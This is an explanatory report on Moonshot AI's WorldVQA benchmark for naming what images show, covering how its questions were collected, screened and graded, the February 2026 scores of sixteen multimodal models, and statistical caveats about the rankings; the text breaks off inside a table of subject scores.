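# Moonshot AI's WorldVQA benchmark and what it shows about visual recognition and confidence

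## What WorldVQA asks and what Moonshot AI reported

WorldVQA is a set of 3,500 questions in which an AI model must name the particular thing a picture shows, such as the species of a bird or the airline that uses a logo. VQA stands for "visual question answering", the usual term for tests in which a model receives an image and a question about it and replies in words. The Chinese company Moonshot AI built the set and released it around the start of February 2026.

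*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026), dated 28 January 2026, reported results for sixteen models, none of which answered even half of the questions correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first with 47.4%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with 46.3%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 36.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 28.0%. The researchers also asked some of the models to state their confidence in their answers, and in every case it was well above their accuracy. Newer models have since passed 50% on a variant named WorldVQA ForceAnswer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the July 2026 announcement of a later model, listed Claude Fable 5 at 56.7% and Kimi K3 at 51.0%.

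Moonshot is a startup best known for its Kimi series of models. The newest, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to become the strongest model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. The WorldVQA paper's nineteen authors all work at Moonshot, so the company wrote and graded a test on which its own model came second. Scores from other laboratories would therefore be useful, though the company's dual role is not a sign of foul play.

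### Describing an image, reasoning about it and naming what is in it

A multimodal model is a language model that takes in images as well as text. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot trained one such model, Kimi K2.5, on roughly 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. A token is a small unit, such as a fragment of a word or a patch of a picture. During such training, a model learns to link how things look with the words that tend to accompany them.

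A model can describe a picture, reason about it, or name what is in it, and it may do one of these well and another badly. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an aerial photograph of a university campus. A description would mention red-brick buildings, lawns with trees and a large white dome. Reasoning might involve estimating how many spectators the stadium under the dome could hold. Naming the campus means answering "Syracuse University". In the paper's example, a model describes the campus accurately but concludes that it is the University of Northern Iowa. The correct reasoning starts from the same dome but identifies it as the Carrier Dome, the home of Syracuse's teams.

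A good description is therefore not enough to get the name right. It also leaves out some of what a picture shows. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) replaced the images in a different test of visual knowledge with written descriptions, and the models' accuracy fell substantially.

Published scores also show that models with similar reasoning ability can differ widely in naming. In Moonshot AI's July table, five models score between 78.9% and 83.0% on MMMU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of expert-level academic questions with images. On the WorldVQA variant, the same five range from 38.5% to 56.7%. GPT 5.6 Sol has the highest MMMU-Pro score of the group but scores only 41.8% on the WorldVQA variant. Five models are too few to establish how the two abilities relate in general, but they are enough to show that a laboratory cannot infer one from the other.

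### The questions and the granularity rule

WorldVQA tests only whether a model can name what an image shows. EvalScope, a software toolkit that runs benchmarks, has its own version of the test, and the documentation for it, *WorldVQA*, classifies the task as "visual entity recognition". An entity is anything with its own specific name. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Introducing WorldVQA*, includes sixteen sample questions. Five of them, slightly shortened, appear below with the reference answer, which is the answer counted as correct.

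| Category | What the question asks for | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nature and environment | The bird in the picture | Chestnut Shortwing |
| Locations and architecture | The natural landmark | Cape of Good Hope |
| Brands, logos and graphic design | The trademark or logo | EgyptAir |
| Entertainment, media and gaming | The character | Bayle the Dread |
| Vehicles and transportation | The attachment or accessory for the vehicle | Roll cage |

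Four more categories cover culture and crafts, objects and products, sports, and notable people. The headline scores exclude notable people because several companies' models refuse to identify faces. About 64% of the questions are in English and the rest are in Chinese. The model has to supply the name without a list of options, so it cannot find the right answer by eliminating implausible ones.

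Zhou and colleagues define the knowledge WorldVQA tests as the link between an image and its "specific proper noun or taxonomic name". The samples follow this definition somewhat loosely. EgyptAir is a proper noun and the Chestnut Shortwing is a species, but a roll cage is a kind of car part, and another sample asks for the medium of an advertisement (direct mail). An entity can be a single headland in South Africa or a whole class of objects.

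Every question follows a rule about how specific the answer must be. If the picture shows a Bichon Frise, a breed of small white dog, the model has to name the breed, and "dog" is wrong. Zhou and colleagues call this granularity alignment; this report calls it the granularity rule. Without it, a model could score points with general answers, such as "bird" for every picture of a bird. The instruction that accompanies every question tells the model to give as much detail as possible.

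An answer less specific than the reference answer is wrong, but a more specific answer can be right if it does not contradict the reference. In one example from the grading instructions, the reference answer is "high winds" and the model suggests a tornado or perhaps a very powerful hurricane. The answer counts as correct because a tornado is a more specific kind of high wind. This is an odd example, since nothing in the reference answer establishes that there was a tornado. When a reference answer is broad, a model can add a false detail and still be marked correct. There is little room for this with a reference answer as narrow as "Chestnut Shortwing".

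The rule affects what the scores mean. A model that calls a Bichon Frise a "dog" gets the same mark as one that calls it a "Maltese", although only the first answer is true. Zhou and colleagues note that models often gave general answers such as "flower" for pictures of nature and culture. Gemini 3 Pro got 47.4% of the questions right. Some of its answers to the other 52.6% must therefore have been true but too broad, and the published score tables do not separate these from misidentifications.

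### Parametric memory and the long tail

The models had to answer from parametric memory, which is what a model can produce from its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) without searching the web or using any other tool. Zhou and colleagues said they aimed to measure "what the model memorizes".

This kind of memory includes nothing from after a model's training ended. In one sample question, the correct answer is the exact model of a pictured phone, the iPhone 17 Pro. GPT-4o, one of the sixteen models on the list, could hardly have learned that name, because OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and Apple released the phone in September 2025. The effect is much stronger in *Worldwide LiveVQA*, a test that draws on news outlets, YouTube videos and academic platforms from August to December 2025. Of the fifteen multimodal models tested, those without web search did about as well as chance.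 Most of WorldVQA's samples show older subjects, such as the Cape of Good Hope, so a failure on them usually needs another explanation.

Moonshot favours rarity as the explanation. A small number of things, which researchers call the head, appear constantly in the text and pictures on the web, such as famous landmarks, big brands and the more popular breeds of dog. A far larger number, called the long tail, each appear rarely. Each training example changes a model's parameters only a little, so the model will probably form a firm link between a thing's appearance and its name after a million examples, but may form none after ten.

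A random sample of pictures from the web would mostly show common things, so Zhou and colleagues had their annotators deliberately choose things ranging from very common to very rare. They also removed every question that all five of their screening models could answer. Both steps lower the scores, and the second was intended to do so.

Press coverage followed in early February, and not all of it made clear that the questions are hard. The headline of The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent* described the task as "basic visual entity recognition". Naming is basic in that it takes a single step, but the questions are not easy, and a model that gets 47.4% of them right would presumably do a lot better on the contents of an ordinary photo album. The article itself does distinguish between common and rare knowledge, and it reports that models do worse on things that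 appear less often.

### Why Moonshot tested naming alone

Tests that combine pictures with factual knowledge existed before WorldVQA, but the case for a new one is that a wrong answer on such tests can leave the cause of the error unclear. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a question that shows only a company's logo and asks what year the company was founded. A model that gives the wrong year may have failed to recognise the logo, or it may have recognised the logo but not known the company's history. These faults have different remedies. The first presumably calls for more or better-labelled pictures in training, and the second for more text.

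Moonshot AI's researchers cut the question down to its first step and ask only whose logo it is. They call this knowledge "atomic", meaning that it does not break down into further steps, and they excluded questions that require arithmetic, a second fact, or reading text in the picture.

Unlike WorldVQA, two existing tests measure more than whether a model can name what it sees. MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, poses expert-level academic problems that take several steps of reasoning, so a model can recognise everything in the picture and still reason incorrectly. *SimpleVQA* (Cheng et al., 2025) is closer to WorldVQA, with about 2,025 short factual questions, but it mixes naming with other kinds of knowledge. One sample question asks which disease a plant has, and another asks which pair of magnets exerts the stronger force.

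Later evidence suggests that the worry about mixed causes was justified. Min and colleagues gave four recent models the 1,257 test questions of ViQuAE, a benchmark that asks for facts about things identified only by a picture. Another language model then read each wrong answer and the reasoning behind it, and judged whether the model had mistaken the thing in the picture for something else. On average, it had done so in 76.3% of the wrong answers. When the researchers replaced the picture with the name, the models answered an average of 84.9% of those questions correctly. Multiplying the two averages gives about 65%, so in roughly two out of three wrong answers the model had misidentified the thing but could supply the fact once it had the name. The overall score doesn't show that most of the errors came from failures of recognition rather than missing facts. The 76.3% figure depends on a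 language model's reading of another model's reasoning, which is an imperfect guide to what went wrong, but the 84.9% figure comes from changing the question and testing the models again.

WorldVQA removes the second step, and to that extent it does what Moonshot wanted. But Zhou and colleagues describe a more ambitious problem, which is to tell whether a fault lies in a model's "eyes" (perception) or its "brain" (memory). A naming test can't settle that by itself, because naming needs both. A model that fails on the Chestnut Shortwing may never have learned what the bird looks like, or it may have learned this but failed to detect the marking it needed to identify the bird. Either failure produces a wrong name, so to tell them apart, researchers have to change the model's input and check whether it then gives the right name.

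## How the questions were chosen and checked

Gemini 3 Pro's score of 47.4% reflects both the model's ability and Moonshot's choice of questions. Moonshot made the test hard and tried to ensure that flaws in the pictures or reference answers didn't cause models to be marked wrong.

### Collecting the things and the pictures

Ten annotators collected the pictures and wrote the questions. Zhou and colleagues describe them as experts with more than a year of experience, but that experience is in evaluating multimodal models rather than in the subjects of the questions. The annotators started from "internal lexicons", presumably Moonshot's own lists of terms, and chose things to ask about in each of the nine categories. For each one, an annotator took a picture from a website that the team trusted and wrote a question that asked for the same level of detail as the answer. The picture could not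 contain labels, watermarks or other text that gave the name away. It also had to rule out reasonable alternatives, and the annotators left out anything that nobody could identify by appearance alone.

Lists compiled at a Chinese company will probably lean towards China, so Moonshot kept things specific to China below half of each category. They make up 36% of the whole set. Where a category had too few things from elsewhere, the team used GPT and Kimi models to generate more by association, and annotators then found pictures for these in the usual way. This step may tilt the set towards things those models can name. The tilt is probably small, because being able to name a thing in text is very different from recognising it in a photograph.

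The 36% share of Chinese questions could matter more. It is large for a test of world knowledge, and it may help models trained on a lot of Chinese material, including Moonshot's own. The published tables break scores down by category but not by language. However, the public data labels each question as Chinese or not, so other laboratories could measure the effect.

The team also removed pictures that models might have seen in training. A model that saw a picture alongside its name can answer by recalling the pair, even if it cannot recognise the thing in any other picture. To find copies, the team used a program that turns each image into a list of numbers, with nearly identical lists for copies of the same image. They compared each candidate with images from LAION, a large open collection of web pictures with captions, and Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They measured the match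 by cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows, so that arrows pointing the same way score 1. The team discarded any picture that scored above 0.95 against an image in either source. To keep the question, annotators replaced the picture with a video screenshot of the same thing.

This method detects near-copies but not different photographs of the same bird. It shouldn't exclude those, because models learn what the bird looks like from such photographs. It also can't detect copies in companies' private training data, which Moonshot could not search. Zhou and colleagues are therefore a little too confident when they conclude that correct answers reflect a model's "genuine internal encyclopedia". But any undetected copies would have raised the scores, so they can't explain why the scores were low.

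### Removing the questions that every screening model answered

Moonshot then gave all the candidate questions to five frontier models (models among the most capable of their time), which Zhou and colleagues do not name. The team dropped the questions that all five could answer and sorted the rest into three difficulty tiers. It then removed some of the easy questions at random so that they would not dominate the set. The examples below come from a copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets.

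| Difficulty tier | Screening models that answered correctly, as printed | Share of the final set | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | More than 3 | 31.16% | Night monkey |
| Medium | 1–2 | 40.77% | Maremma Sheepdog |
| Hard | 0 | 28.07% | Munchkin cat |

Under the printed rule, a question that exactly three models answered belongs to no tier. The three tiers' shares add up to 100%, so Moonshot either put those questions in one of the tiers or left them out of the set. The simplest explanation is that "more than 3" should read "3 or more".

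On that reading, the five models' average accuracy during screening, on the questions that survived, must have been between 26.8% and 41.2%. Moonshot did not report this range, which is calculated here from the published shares of easy and medium questions. The lower figure assumes that exactly three models answered each easy question correctly and one answered each medium question correctly, for an average of 3 × 0.3116 + 1 × 0.4077 ≈ 1.34 correct answers out of five. The upper figure assumes four correct answers to each easy question and two to each medium question, for an average of 4 × 0.3116 + 2 × 0.4077 ≈ 2.06 out of five.

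Other assumptions change the limits only slightly. If questions with three correct answers counted as medium, the average could reach 49.4%, still below half. The shares also cover all 3,500 questions, including the 500 about notable people that the headline scores leave out. (The public release by Zhou and colleagues also omits these because of copyright concerns, leaving 3,000.) In the most extreme case, where all 500 were hard, the average on the other 3,000 could have reached only about 48%, if easy again means three or four correct answers.

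The selection process therefore guaranteed a low average, but it did not prevent a single model from scoring above 50%. One screening model could have scored 71.9% by answering every easy and medium question correctly, and a model outside the five could have scored even higher by also answering hard questions. No model passed 50%, which is a real result but not a very surprising one, given that five of the best models averaged at most 41% on the set.

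Zhou and colleagues defend the screening as a way to avoid a ceiling effect, where most models score so close to 100% that the test is no longer useful for comparing them. They write that the tiers are not meant to "trap" particular models and that reducing the number of easy questions keeps the set useful for later models.

This defence is largely sound for comparisons among the five screening models. A question that all five answer correctly adds one point to each model's total, so removing it leaves the gaps between their totals unchanged. The hard questions did not separate the five either, because none of them answered any correctly. Those questions were meant for later models, and they may have begun to be useful by July, when two models passed 50% on the forced-answer version.

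The defence does not make 47.4% an estimate of how often Gemini 3 Pro can name what it sees. Estimating that would require knowing how many questions Moonshot removed. If it had dropped 1,000 that Gemini could answer, for example, putting them back would raise Gemini's score to about 61%, and would probably reduce its measured overconfidence too. Zhou and colleagues give neither the number of candidates nor the number removed. Other teams have published such counts. For *ARCH-B* (2026), a test with automatically generated questions, researchers gave 2,200 candidates to four named models and sent human reviewers the 1,013 that no more than two answered correctly. Of these, 147 were answered correctly by none of the models, 256 by one and 610 by two, for an average accuracy of 36%. An average that low is evidently normal for a test made this way.

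The tiers are also somewhat circular, because questions were classed as hard when models did badly on them. This partly explains why models do badly on the hard tier. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) avoids this problem by basing difficulty on the scientific classification of living things rather than on models' answers. Logos and film characters have no such classification, so the method would be difficult to copy for them. Moonshot instead compared its tiers afterwards with how often the names occur in a large vocabulary.

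### Whether screening treats the models equally

Removing questions that all five screening models answered correctly affects those five equally, but it favors any other model that would have missed some of them. If Moonshot removed 100 such questions and a sixth model would have answered 90 correctly, each of the five would lose 100 correct answers, while the sixth would lose 90 correct answers and 10 wrong ones.

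Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proved a general version of this. When a panel of models filters questions, a member never scores higher on the questions that survive than on those that would have survived if an outside model had taken its place. This holds as long as the same answers are used for voting and scoring. The member's vote matters only when the other votes don't settle whether a question stays, and in those cases the question is kept if the member fails it and removed if the member answers it correctly.

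The direction of the effect follows from algebra, but its size doesn't, so Li measured it on old results from two tests. With panels of eight, a member lost about 4.1 points on BigCodeBench, a programming test, and 6.5 points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Larger panels reduced the loss, to 0.4 points with 96 models on BigCodeBench and 1.0 point with 64 on MMLU. WorldVQA's panel of five is smaller still, but Li's figures don't carry over directly, because Li's panels removed questions that about half of the members answered, whereas WorldVQA drops a question outright only if all five do. The loss also shrank to about a third when Li scored the members on answers to a different version of the prompt that wasn't used in the voting. If Moonshot tested its screening models again for the final table, their loss may be smaller for a similar reason.

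Earlier work found larger distortions. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four language tests with each of 18 models in turn. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal representations and removed the questions that most of these classifiers got right. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when it served as the filter, and none rose. The rankings also varied with the choice of filter, perhaps partly because the filtered scores were so close that a handful of answers could reorder them.

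Each of those filters was a single model, and Phang and colleagues suggested that a mixed panel might spread the harm. Later studies of panels found smaller effects. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) selected questions with a panel of seven models. Leaving out one panel member at a time did not change the ranking, and the bias was no more than 3% for mid-ranked models. Li also looked at MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that excludes questions more than half of eight models answered correctly. Five of the eight scored 1.7 points lower on the remaining questions than comparable models outside the panel, after allowing for their scores on the full set. However, among models that scored clearly above guessing, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, about as many as in random selections of questions.

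The ranking of most models on WorldVQA is therefore probably reliable, but the top two may be in the wrong order. Gemini 3 Pro beat Kimi K2.5 by 1.1 points, or about 33 questions out of 3,000. If only one of them was a screening model, its handicap could be larger than that gap. If both were, or neither was, the screening is little help in deciding which is better. The names of the screening models would show which case applies, and Li recommends that every such test publish them, along with the exact screening rule, how it treats ties and each model's answers.

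*WorldBench* (Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues, 2026) discloses its filtering more fully. The test has 2,000 multiple-choice questions about varied images, and annotators revised each question until at least one frontier model got it wrong. WorldVQA imposes the same condition by dropping questions that all five models answer correctly. The *WorldBench* paper lists the models used for each batch of questions and stars them in the results. Readers can therefore see that Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 64.0%, even though it had helped to filter 542 of the questions.

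GPT-5.4 scored 53.0% in the starred version and 58.2% in an unstarred one, but the unstarred version also spent more effort on reasoning, so filtering may not explain the difference. The same difficulty affects *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, which compares 15 models from the families used for filtering with three from outside. The researchers attribute the large difference between the groups to strong Claude and GPT models in the first group, not to the filtering. Such comparisons are weak evidence, but nobody can make one for WorldVQA without the names of the screening models.

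A model that guesses among four options on WorldBench is right a quarter of the time, and Yin and colleagues did not reduce the number of questions that most models could answer. WorldBench's higher top score therefore does not mean that naming is harder than reasoning about pictures.

### Gemini 3 Pro as the auditor

Moonshot also used Gemini 3 Pro to check the questions. The model was given each picture with its question and reference answer, and asked whether the picture alone was enough to prove the answer. Its instructions were to "believe only what is seen; reject all speculation". It had to judge whether the picture was clear enough, supported only this answer, and contained everything the question required. It then chose one of three verdicts: the picture supports the answer, the evidence is inconclusive, or the picture contradicts the answer. Only questions that passed every check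 entered the final set.

This might have favoured Gemini in the results. To confirm that a picture shows a Chestnut Shortwing rather than a similar bird, the auditor needs to be able to tell them apart. If Gemini tended to return "inconclusive" for things it did not know, the audit would have removed questions that Gemini was likely to get wrong. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) raises a similar concern about its own data. The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 could solve, and they expected this to favour GPT-5's family. Their filter is stronger than Moonshot's, because GPT-5 had to find the answers itself, whereas Gemini was shown them.

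Seeing the answer could also have made Gemini too lenient, so that it accepted any answer roughly consistent with the picture. The audit would then have barely raised Gemini's score, but it would also have caught few mistakes. A later experiment suggests that leniency is a real risk. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for wrong labels in sets of photographs. On pictures that other models had failed, they found 68% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, they jointly found only one of the roughly 14 that a human annotator had marked.

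Moonshot does not report how many questions Gemini rejected, so the size of any advantage is unknown. If the audit removed a few dozen questions that Kimi K2.5 could answer and Gemini could not, that would account for Gemini's whole lead over Kimi. The audit is much less likely to explain Gemini's lead of more than 300 questions over Claude Opus 4.5. If Gemini was also a screening model, the two roles would have had opposite effects on its score.

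### Wrong reference answers among the hard questions

When all five screening models fail a question, the picture may show something rare, or the reference answer may be wrong. A model rarely gives the same wrong name as the annotator, so nearly all questions with wrong reference answers end up in the hard tier. If 2% of the 3,500 questions had wrong reference answers, for example, they would make up about 7% of the hard tier.

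Guo measured the effect on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs whose 50,000 validation images other researchers had since relabelled by hand. About 11% of the original labels were wrong, but the error rate was 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 of Guo's main classifiers got wrong. Each time the share of surviving images halved, the error rate among them rose by a factor of about 1.4. WorldVQA's hard tier makes up just over a quarter of the final set and made up a smaller share of the candidates. If the same factor applied, the hard tier would have started with at least about twice the error rate of the candidates as a whole.

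Guo's classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels, so the comparison with WorldVQA is loose. But Guo also tested six multimodal models on VQA v2, an older set of questions about pictures. There, an answer counted as disputed when fewer than half of ten annotators had given it. Questions with disputed answers made up 19% of the sample and 66% of the questions that all six models failed.

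According to Zhou and colleagues, people reviewed every hard question a second time to confirm that it was hard because the thing was rare, and not because the picture was ambiguous or the label wrong. This is the right remedy, but it has had mixed results elsewhere. For ImageNet-A, people selected clear images after the screening, and Guo found no more errors in it than in ImageNet as a whole. After 2,280 images with debatable labels were removed from ImageNet-Hard, 32% of its images from ImageNet still had no correct label. In *CARTE* (2026), a test of knowledge about France with a hard tier also based on model failures, a second human check of all 149 suspiciously hard questions supported their validity. Moonshot does not report how many of its roughly 980 hard questions the reviewers corrected or removed, so readers cannot tell which of these cases WorldVQA resembles.

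Two questions in the data that Zhou and colleagues released give some reason for doubt. One of the hard questions shows a Munchkin, a fairly well-known short-legged cat, whereas the night monkey was easy. The problem may have been the picture, or the models may have mistaken the animal for an ordinary cat, since short legs are not obvious from every angle. The other question asks what kind of rabbit is in the picture, and the reference answer is "Cat-rabbit", which is not a standard English breed name and may be a literal translation from Chinese. A model that gave the usual English name could be marked wrong. That question is in the medium tier, so the second review did not cover it. Two cases prove little about 3,500 questions, but a random sample checked by specialists would show how common such cases are.

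### The missing human score

In Moonshot's remaining check, an annotator answered each question without having seen the reference answer. When the annotator's answer differed from the reference answer, the team examined the question and deleted it if it found a factual error or an ambiguous picture. The rate of agreement would have been a first estimate of how well people do, but Zhou and colleagues do not report it. They also do not say whether the annotators could look things up. The annotators probably could, since it is hard to believe that one person could name a Chestnut Shortwing, a car part and a video game boss from memory. In that case, their score would not have been comparable with those of models that had to answer without a search engine.

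Without a human score, it is unclear what 47.4% should be compared with. Most people would probably do far worse than Gemini 3 Pro on these questions, because few know both birds and Chinese antiquities. Specialists who answered only the questions in their own field might do far better. Yin and colleagues do not give a human score for WorldBench either, since their 12 volunteers judged how varied the images were and did not answer the questions. A useful human baseline for WorldVQA would need at least two figures, one for ordinary people working from memory and one for specialists in each category.

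## The scores of sixteen models

Moonshot gave all sixteen models the same questions in the same words, and another language model marked the answers. The wording and the marking both affect the scores, though probably less than the choice of questions does.

### How the answers were marked

Zhou and colleagues put a request for as much detail as possible before each question. The request gives fair notice of the granularity rule, but it also encourages long answers. EvalScope sends only the question, so its scores may differ a little from Moonshot's.

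The judge model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It received the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, but not the picture, so it had to decide from the text alone whether two names meant the same thing. This can be difficult because some of the reference answers that Zhou and colleagues released use less common names, such as "Greek Hound" for the Hellenic Hound and "European Russian Laika" for the Russo-European Laika. If the judge fails to match these synonyms, it will mark a correct answer wrong.

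Zhou and colleagues checked 160 randomly chosen gradings by hand and agreed with all but three (98.1%). With a sample this small, the judge's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 5.4%. Mistakes in both directions would largely cancel out, but if 1.9% of the gradings were wrong, all in the same direction, a model's total would be off by about 56 answers. Only 33 answers separate Gemini 3 Pro from Kimi K2.5. Zhou and colleagues do not report which way the three mistakes went.

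The audit was also a weak test of the judge's third mark, "unattempted". The sixteen models left an average of 3.1% of questions unattempted, so a random sample of 160 gradings would include only about five such answers. OpenAI avoided this problem when it checked the judge for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short, text-only factual questions graded with the same three marks. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, read 100 answers with each mark and disagreed with the judge on two of the 300.

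Judge models are known to have trouble with long answers. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) looked for answers that were hard for SimpleQA's judge to mark. They had it mark each answer ten times with high randomness, then read the ones whose marks varied most. Some of these were correct but included extra information, and others hedged or politely declined to answer. They then rewrote the judge's instructions so that only the part that directly answers the question counts. If a model lists several candidates without settling on one, the judge now marks the question as not attempted.

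Moonshot's published instructions allow extra information that does not conflict with the reference answer, but they do not cover answers that list several candidates. If the reference answer is "Greek Hound" and a model answers "a Greek Hound, or possibly a Beagle", the judge could mark this correct because it contains the right name, or incorrect because a Beagle is a different breed.

The "high winds" example in the instructions doesn't resolve this. The model in it doesn't choose between a tornado and a hurricane, but its answer also mentions "extremely high winds", so it would pass anyway.

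Moonshot and OpenAI also grade overly general answers differently. Under OpenAI's rules, an answer counts as not attempted if it neither contains the full reference answer nor contradicts it, which would include "dog" for a Bichon Frise. Moonshot counts "dog" as incorrect. Moonshot's rule doesn't affect accuracy, but it lowers the share of attempted questions that a model gets right. If a tenth of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers were true but too broad, OpenAI's rule would raise that share from 47.7% to 50.3%.

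### Accuracy, correct given attempted and the F-score

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. Correct given attempted divides the same number by only the questions that the model tried to answer. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that lies closer to the lower figure. GPT-5.1 answered 24.5% of the questions correctly and left 16.3% unattempted, so its scores work out as follows:

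- Correct given attempted: 24.5 / (100 − 16.3) = 29.3%
- F-score: 2 × 24.5 × 29.3 / (24.5 + 29.3) = 26.7%

The published F-scores are correct, but Zhou and colleagues describe the calculation incorrectly. They write that the F-score combines correct given attempted with the attempt rate, the share of questions that the model tried to answer. By that definition, GPT-5.1 would score 43.4% and Gemini 3 Pro would score 64.5%, although no model is supposed to have reached 50%. Apart from rounding, the scores of all sixteen models instead match the harmonic mean of accuracy and correct given attempted, which is how Wei and colleagues define the F-score.

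The three measures are most useful when models differ in how readily they answer. Haas and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same F-score, 28.3% and 28.2%. But Claude attempted 35.5% of the questions and got 54.1% of those right, while Gemini attempted 96.9% and got 28.7% of those right. No pair of models on WorldVQA shows such a contrast, because most of them answered nearly every question, with GPT-5.1 the main exception.

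GPT-5.1 was more cautious than the other models, but about 71% of the answers it gave were wrong, so Zhou and colleagues are too generous when they cite it as a model that "answers only when certain". Its caution did not make its answers much more reliable. GPT-5.2 attempted far more questions and got 29.5% of those right, compared with 29.3% for GPT-5.1.

Skipping questions also lowers a model's accuracy, because a skipped question counts the same as a wrong answer. GPT-5.1 scored 24.5% and GPT-5.2 scored 28.0%. If GPT-5.1 had answered the questions it skipped and done as well on them as on the others, it would have scored 29.3%. It would probably have done worse on them, so its score would presumably have been between 24.5% and 29.3%. Much of the 3.5-point gap between the two models may therefore come from a difference in how often they answer.

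The F-score discourages guessing only a little. The definition simplifies to

F = 2 × accuracy / (1 + attempt rate)

and it follows that one more guess raises the score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. For GPT-5.1 that threshold is about 13%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score rewards guessing, and suggest subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer as an alternative. With a penalty of one point, every model in Moonshot's table would have a negative score, and GPT-5.1 (−34.7 per 100 questions) would overtake GPT-5.2 (−38.6).

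How often a model attempts an answer also depends on the prompt's instructions about guessing. For its own run of *SimpleQA Verified*, the research group Epoch AI used a prompt that describes the test as a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers, and it reports plain accuracy. Moonshot's main prompt neither invites guesses nor permits the model to pass, so the unattempted column shows how often each model declines to answer by default.

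### The February 2026 results

Zhou and colleagues reported these scores for the eight subjects that count towards the total. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Company | Accuracy | Unattempted | Correct given attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 47.4 | 0.6 | 47.7 | 47.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 46.3 | 2.1 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 36.9 | 0.1 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
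| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 36.8 | 3.4 | 38.1 | 37.5 |
| Seed 1.5 Vision Pro | ByteDance | 34.9 | 1.6 | 35.5 | 35.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 28.0 | 5.4 | 29.5 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 24.5 | 16.3 | 29.3 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Alibaba | 23.5 | 0.0 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 22.2 | 9.1 | 24.4 | 23.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI | 21.1 | 0.1 | 21.1 | 21.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 20.0 | 8.0 | 21.8 | 20.9 |
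| GLM-4.6V | Zhipu AI | 19.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 18.9 | 0.2 | 19.0 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Alibaba | 17.7 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Zhipu AI | 14.8 | 0.1 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| Kimi-VL-16B | Moonshot AI | 12.0 | 3.3 | 12.4 | 12.2 |

A different set of 3,000 questions, chosen in the same way, would have given slightly different scores. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 47.4% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.8 points either way (1.96 × √(0.474 × 0.526 / 3,000)). The top of that range is 49.2%, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain why Gemini 3 Pro scored below 50%. The 9.4-point gap between Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is far too large to be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 are effectively tied, with a difference of about three questions.

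Gemini 3 Pro's lead of 1.1 points over Kimi K2.5 is also within the margin of error. Both models answered the same questions, so the lead's significance depends on how many questions only one of them got right. A lead of 33 questions would be statistically significant at the 95% level only if there were fewer than about 280 such questions. If the two models' successes were unrelated, there would be about 1,500. The true number is probably lower, since both models will tend to succeed on the easier questions, but it is hard to believe that models from two different companies differed on fewer than one question in ten. The results therefore don't show which model is better at naming things, and Kimi has the higher F-score in five of the eight subjects.

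Moonshot's report on its model, *Kimi K2.5*, lists the same scores for five of the sixteen models and describes the settings in more detail. Moonshot averaged its image tests over three runs, which reduces the effect of chance in a model's answers but not in the choice of questions. It ran the competing models at high reasoning settings, so Kimi's rank was not the result of weakly configured rivals.

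A technical fault may still have lowered GPT-5.2's score. In about 10% of cases on Moonshot's vision tests, the model returned nothing after three retries, and Moonshot counted these failures as wrong answers. If the failure rate was the same on WorldVQA, GPT-5.2 was right about 31% of the time when it responded, which would have left it in sixth place.

Reports also differ on which version of Qwen3-VL-235B scored 23.5%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the score to the Instruct version, which answers directly, whereas *Kimi K2.5* attributes it to the Thinking version, which reasons first. The two versions may have scored the same, but a labelling mistake seems more likely. Until Moonshot resolves this, the figure is poor evidence on whether reasoning helps a model name things.

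### Which subjects were hardest

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the subject scores that the models are "pop-culture savvy" but know little about nature and human heritage. The table below gives the F-scores of the two leading models and the average for all sixteen, calculated here from the published figures. The question counts come from EvalScope.

| Subject | Questions | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2.5 | Average of all sixteen |
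|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 142 | 59.4 | 64.8 | 38.2 |
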